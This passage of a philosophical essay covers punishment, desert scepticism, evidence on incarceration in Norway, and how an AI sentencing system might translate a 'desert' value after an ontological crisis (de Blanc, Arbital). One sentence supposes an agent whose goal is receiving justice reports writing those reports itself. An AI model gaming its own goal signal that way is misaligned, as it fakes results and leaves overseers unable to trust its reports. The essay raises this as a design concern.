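McCormick also worries about respect for victims. Caruso's supporters can point to a 2016 survey by the Alliance for Safety and Justice, an American reform group, in which crime victims preferred rehabilitation to punishment by two to one. But the survey asked what the justice system should focus on, and a victim could prefer rehabilitation in general and still want their own attacker to suffer.

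### Funishment

Smilansky thinks a justice system based on scepticism about desert would defeat itself. In *Hard Determinism and Punishment*, he argues that sceptics who want to be just can't confine people in anything like today's prison conditions. On their view, no offender deserves to lose his liberty, so the state owes offenders generous compensation for taking it. Smilansky calls the result "funishment", and once suggested that it would resemble a stay in a five-star hotel. He argues that such pleasant confinement would be a poor deterrent, so crime would rise and the state would have to confine even more people who don't deserve it.

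The argument depends on how much compensation the state owes. If it must compensate Lee fully, he will be no worse off confined than free, and the threat of confinement will have no deterrent effect. Pereboom thinks the state owes only decent accommodation and help with rehabilitation. Smilansky answers that even a two-star hotel would deter too few people. However, most people would hate to spend ten years in any hotel they couldn't leave. Quarantined patients are also owed good care, but it would be surprising if quarantine were unjust whenever the state didn't compensate them for everything they missed.

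Pereboom also points to Norway, where prisons are like two-star hotels, and says that crime and reoffending are much lower there than in the United States. He acknowledges that the reasons are complex. The two countries also differ in wealth, inequality and access to guns, so we can't infer from the comparison what American crime rates would be if American prisons became more pleasant.

### What prison does to reoffending in Norway

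*Incarceration, Recidivism, and Employment* (Bhuller, Dahl and colleagues, 2020) is a better-controlled study. It uses data from Norway, where courts assign cases at random to judges who vary in strictness. Simply comparing people who went to prison with people who didn't would be misleading, because judges tend to imprison those who were more likely to reoffend anyway.

Suppose a strict judge imprisons 600 of 1,000 defendants, a lenient one imprisons 400 of another 1,000, and 58 fewer of the strict judge's defendants reoffend. If chance decided which judge each defendant got, the 200 extra prison sentences probably explain the difference, which is 29 per cent of 200. The researchers' actual estimate was that prison reduced reoffending over five years by 29 percentage points. It also reduced criminal charges by 11 per person. Simply comparing people who went to prison with people who didn't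 would have suggested that prison makes people worse.

The improvement came from people who had not been working before prison. They joined employment programmes and later worked and earned more. In an earlier version of the study, Bhuller, Dahl and colleagues (2016) found that prison did not affect reoffending among people who had been working, but did lasting damage to their employment. This counts against imprisoning someone like Ruth, at least if the purpose is to stop her from stealing again.

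The study supports the claim that prison can rehabilitate people, but it poses a difficulty for the principle of least infringement. The estimate applies to defendants whom a strict judge would imprison and a lenient one would not, and these are the people Caruso would most like to keep out of prison. He could answer that the state should offer the same employment programmes outside prison. The researchers compared prison with other Norwegian sentences, so they can't tell whether decent conditions caused the improvement or whether a harsher prison would have done as well. They also can't say much about Lee, whom almost any judge would imprison. They measured what happened to the defendants, whereas Smilansky worries about other people whom the threat of prison might deter.

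### Will neuroscience change the law?

Sceptics might not have to win these arguments if the public loses interest in retribution. In 2004 the psychologist Joshua Greene and the neuroscientist Jonathan Cohen predicted that it would. They accepted that responsibility under legal doctrine depends only on whether an offender was reasonably rational, so neuroscience doesn't formally challenge the doctrine. But they thought people support retribution because they imagine a mind that chooses independently of the brain. They expected this to become harder to imagine as scientists explain in more detail how brains produce crimes, and the law eventually to justify punishment only by its effects.

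Morse replies that the criminal law rests on everyday psychology, which explains what people do by their beliefs, desires and intentions. To threaten the law, neuroscientists would have to show that nobody acts for reasons, and showing that brain activity causes behaviour doesn't establish that. He also thinks it is a mistake to treat a cause as an excuse, since every act has causes and the law excuses only some acts.

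Morse is right that the law excuses Owen because he was asleep, not because his sleepwalking had causes. But that doesn't answer Greene and Cohen, who were predicting what the public will come to feel. So far the evidence for their prediction is weak. Genschow's experiment with judges doesn't support it, and Caruso reports that the American Law Institute, an influential body of lawyers, revised its model criminal code to make desert the dominant principle in sentencing, the opposite of what Greene and Cohen expected.

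Findings about the brain could also make people harsher. Pereboom cites a 2002 study of 442 New Zealand men by Avshalom Caspi and colleagues. Men who had been abused or neglected as children and also had a particular variant of one gene made up 12 per cent of the group, but accounted for 44 per cent of its violent convictions. A juror might pity such a man or want to lock him up for longer. And people who gave up retribution because of bypassing, the belief that our decisions have no effect on what we do if the mind is a mechanism, would have reached Pereboom's conclusion through faulty reasoning.

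## What an AI should do when its world model has no libertarian agency

An AI system that learns how brains work could make the same mistake. Suppose its designers want it to help people get what they deserve, and they describe desert in terms of an undetermined power to choose. As it learns more, it adopts a better model of the world, in which physical processes produce every human choice and nobody has that power. People who reach this conclusion usually still feel angry at thieves, but the system may have only its written goal to go on, and it has to work out whether that goal still applies to Ruth.

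### When the model changes and the goal doesn't

A programmer can give an agent a goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible state of the world according to how good it is. These states belong to the agent's own model of the world, or ontology, so if the agent adopts a new model, the old numbers may not apply to anything in it. Peter de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*.

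De Blanc's example is an agent that knows only classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model without atoms, it can no longer tell how well it is doing. People can have similar crises. LessWrong's wiki entry *Ontological crisis* gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God, as Vargas's Friedrich does, and has to rebuild his preferences.

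A designer could avoid the problem by defining the goal over the agent's perceptions, since the range of possible perceptions stays the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because we want the agent to change the world, and its perceptions are only a proxy that it might learn to manipulate. For example, an agent whose only goal was to receive reports of justice could write the reports itself.

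De Blanc's own procedure translates the goal, a utility function U defined on the old model O₀, into the new model O₁. He looks for a map φ that matches each state of O₁ with the states of O₀ it most resembles, giving each match a probability. The value of a new state is then the average of U over the old states matched with it, weighted by those probabilities.

In his simplest example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

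To find φ, de Blanc adds a second map from the old model to the new one and adjusts both maps together so that each model simulates the other as well as possible. Suppose the agent is in square 2 of the new corridor. φ translates this position into the old model, the old model predicts the effect of a step to the right, and the second map translates the result back. That result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The two models' predictions of what the agent will see should also match. De Blanc measures any mismatch by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. His program began with random maps and improved them in small steps. The best of ten runs gave these matches.

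| Square in the new corridor | Matching square in the old corridor | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The agent should therefore go to the right end, as most people would expect. The new middle square has no clear match. If the goal had been to stand in the second square from the left, the same map would have given the middle square a value of about 0.5.

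De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and needs too much computation for large ones. It also seems badly suited to a value such as desert. De Blanc wants the map to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how people have labeled their states, so he matches states by what they predict. But whether Ruth deserves to suffer makes no difference to what she will do next or what a camera will record. The method might match free choices in the old model with reasons-responsive choices in the new one because both predict that Ruth will steal when the owner is away. This would not show that a reasons-responsive choice can justify punishing her.

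### Rescuing a value

*Rescuing the utility function*, an article on the online reference site Arbital, proposes that if something we value, X, turns out to be made of Y, we should by default value Y as we valued X. Other considerations can override this default. The article presents it as a claim about what we ought to do, and lists moral responsibility among the values that may need rescuing. A comment on *Two More Decision Theory Problems for Humans* attributes the article to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, and dates it to 2016.

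Its main example is heat. Suppose people valued warmth for its own sake, and wanted the world to be warm even where nobody could feel it. Scientists then prove that heat is the disordered motion of particles. A bath is still as warm as before, and its warmth consists of the moving particles. But imagining particles in motion doesn't give anyone a feeling of warmth, so people might despair and say that there is no such thing as heat. According to the article, they would be making a claim about value, that only a basic, irreducible heat would be worth having, which physicists haven't discovered.

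The article describes three agents who might face this discovery. The first is confused because it values warmth but can't find it in its new model, and it wants to resolve the conflict. The second has erased its concern for warmth and doesn't want it back. The third has reattached its concern for warmth to the motion of particles and is content with that.

The agent that erased the value and the agent that rebound it are both consistent, since neither wants to change. So the confused agent can't decide which to become by aiming at consistency alone. Asking them wouldn't help either, because each would judge by the values it already has. The article instead appeals to the confused agent's intuitions, and suggests that it isn't very sensible to end up valuing nothing at all.

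This appeal works well for happiness, because an agent that stopped caring about happiness when it learned about neurons would lose nearly everything that mattered to it. It is much weaker for desert, because a system that stopped wanting wrongdoers to suffer could still care about safety, honesty and people's welfare.

### Why options seem open

Even a system that gives up on desert should not conclude that Ruth's deliberation made no difference. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Possibility and Could-ness*, explains why options would seem open even to a fully determined mind. A simple planning program starts from the current state and keeps a growing list of states reachable from there. If it can get from San Jose to San Francisco, and from San Francisco to Berkeley, it can add Berkeley to the list without going anywhere. It has to count its basic actions as reachable from the start, or it would have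 nothing to search through.

The program has to work out what would follow if it took action A, do the same for action B, and compare the results. Even if its code and starting state already determine which action it will take, it can't identify that action until it finishes the comparison.

Yudkowsky thinks that human brains plan in a similar way, and that we experience the label "reachable" as the feeling that we could do something. We then mistake a feature of our planning for a feature of the world. When people hear that the world is deterministic, they take it to mean that every action but one is impossible, which seems to contradict their feeling that they could take other actions.

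On this account, "I could jump off this cliff" means that I would jump if I wanted to. This can be true even if it is certain that I will never want to. G. E. Moore said much the same in 1912, and the hypnotised man who can't want to go for a walk is a problem for both accounts. Yudkowsky could be wrong about what freedom requires and still be right about why choosing feels open. He supports his explanation of that feeling with a comparison between minds and programs rather than with experiments, so it remains a hypothesis. If it is correct, determined agents would also feel that their choices are open, so libertarians can't use the feeling as evidence.

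In *Thou Art Physics*, also from 2008, Yudkowsky suggests that people make the mistake philosophers call bypassing because they picture themselves and physics as rival causes of the future. He adds that choice, control and moral responsibility require at least some determinism, since nobody could control anything in complete chaos. Kane could accept this, because he thinks only some choices are undetermined.

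### Translating "people should get what they deserve"

Discussions of ontological crises usually rely on examples with a fairly obvious solution, as *Ontological Crises* (2018) points out. Desert is harder. As an invented test, suppose that a court uses an AI system to recommend sentences, and that its desert value consists of two rules:

- If someone does wrong by an undetermined choice, it is good in itself that they suffer in proportion to the wrong.
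- Nobody else may be made to suffer.

The system's new model contains no undetermined choices. If the system keeps both rules unchanged, everyone falls under the second, and it isn't allowed to recommend even a fine. Leaving the value alone would therefore drastically change what the system recommends.

The designers could instead replace "undetermined choice" with reasons-responsive control. They could redefine desert using Vargas's practice, in which people deserve blame under rules that help everyone become better moral agents. Or they could delete both rules and rely on the system's other values, such as public safety. The table compares the results, including what each version of the system would tell the all-knowing judge who deals with Ruth after her death.

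| | Ruth, who planned the theft | Owen, who was asleep | Ruth, before the all-knowing judge | Anna, if punishing her would calm the customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons-responsive control | Punish in proportion to the theft | Don't punish | Make her worse off | Don't punish |
| Vargas's practice | Blame, and punish only as a beneficial practice would | Don't punish | No reason to make her worse off | Don't punish |
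| Deletion | Punish only if it does enough good | Punish only if it does enough good | No reason to make her worse off | Punish if it does enough good |

Deletion is dangerous for Anna because it removes her protection along with the reason for making Ruth suffer. Smilansky fears that officials who stopped believing in desert would drop both too. The designers could instead delete only the first rule and rewrite the second to protect people who have done nothing wrong. This would be closer to what sceptics such as Pereboom want.

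Arbital's default doesn't settle which translation the designers should use. Heat was easy to translate because moving particles do everything that heat was supposed to do, such as melting ice. Desert was supposed to distinguish Ruth from Owen and also to make Ruth's suffering good. Reasons-responsive control can do the first, so it has a good claim to inherit that part of the value. Sceptics and compatibilists who believe in basic desert disagree about whether it can also do the second. The default applies only when X really is made of Y, so it can't settle whether basic desert is made of anything.

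The article discusses concepts that split. Suppose people had valued the heat of a fire and the "heat" of chilli peppers as one thing. On learning that these differ, they might go on valuing both, or decide that they had cared about only one. The right rescue is less obvious in such cases, according to the article. Desert is even harder, because fires and chillies both exist, whereas basic desert may not. Philosophers face a similar choice when they ask which reference-fixing convention applies to "free will".

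Yudkowsky's own view of responsibility leaves the same gap. In *Causality and Moral Responsibility*, he says that if an alien had created Lenin knowing he would enslave millions, Lenin would still be "a jerk". Mele's Ernie is in much the same position, because a goddess designed his zygote. One commenter replied that this is fine if responsibility means the ability to respond to moral considerations, but that blameworthiness is something more. The commenter is right, because we can think badly of Lenin's character without thinking he deserves to suffer.

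The system could instead go back to what people felt before they had a theory. Suppose people had come to believe that heat was a fluid called caloric, and that this fluid made warmth good. After learning that caloric doesn't exist, they wouldn't have to look for the nearest thing to it, such as electricity. They could start again from their liking for warmth. If libertarian free will is a theory that people invented to explain their anger at wrongdoers, the system could likewise drop the theory and start from the anger. But surveys haven't settled whether people have such a theory, and starting from anger would only bring back Nichols's dispute with the sceptics over whether a basic wish to retaliate deserves any trust.

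The system might assign some probability to each possibility, as de Blanc's map does with the middle square. Suppose it counts a year of deserved suffering as +10 and a year of undeserved suffering as −10. If it is 51 per cent confident that Ruth deserves a year in prison, the expected value is 0.51 × 10 − 0.49 × 10 = 0.2, so it will recommend prison even though it is almost as likely that she doesn't deserve it. If undeserved suffering counts as −90 instead, it will recommend prison only when it is more than 90 per cent confident that she deserves it. Caruso's argument about the burden of proof supports weights closer to the second pair.

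Choosing the weights is a moral decision, and the system shouldn't make it alone. The value belongs to the people it works for, who are confused about it. Arbital's article also says that it may be lucky that humans can't rewrite their own minds, because someone who has decided to give up a value still has the old feelings and can change their mind. An AI that erased its concern for desert might have nothing left to make it reconsider. It would be safer for the system to explain to people how their concept has split, ask what they want, and keep protecting Owen and Anna until they answer. Meanwhile, it can recommend restrictions that public safety requires without treating Ruth's suffering as good.

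### Could the AI itself have free will?

List argues that an AI system could have free will of its own if it met the three conditions he sets for people: intentional agency, alternative possibilities and control over its actions. He doesn't claim that any current system meets them. To find out, he says, we should ask whether treating the system as an agent that chooses between options best explains its behaviour.

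A chess computer fails this test. We can say that it considers the legal moves and chooses the best, but we can explain it equally well, and perhaps more simply, without referring to choice, as a rule that turns each position into the next. Yudkowsky's planning program would presumably fail for the same reason, although it treats its options as reachable. So on List's view, a system can search through options without having free will.

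We may be unable in practice to explain a much more complex system in terms of individual computing operations, and may need to mention its goals and beliefs. List then says that deterministic code, like a deterministic brain, can leave several options open at the level of agency.

Critics doubt that language models have stable beliefs, because the models merely produce statistically likely text and may contradict themselves from one conversation to the next. List, following Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, treats whether they have such beliefs as largely an empirical question, since a system trained to predict text might do better if it represented the world accurately. He also doesn't think it matters that many systems act only when prompted, and compares them to hibernating animals, whose agency is dormant for part of the time. Finally, he denies that free will requires consciousness.

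One difficulty is that a system might seem to lose its free will when engineers learn to explain it more simply. List can reply that a good explanation is only evidence of agency and doesn't create it, so the engineers would have discovered that the system never had free will. But then neuroscientists could discover the same about us if they found a manageable explanation of human behaviour that left out choices. List thinks this unlikely, because the social sciences depend so heavily on treating people as agents.

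Free will in List's sense isn't enough for moral responsibility, which also requires a capacity for moral thought. On his view, great apes probably have free will but largely lack that capacity. An AI with both might be a candidate for responsibility. If the court's system had both, and had translated desert into reasons-responsive control, it would have to apply that translation to itself. Its designers would then have to consider whether it could suffer, and whether it could deserve to suffer for a bad recommendation.
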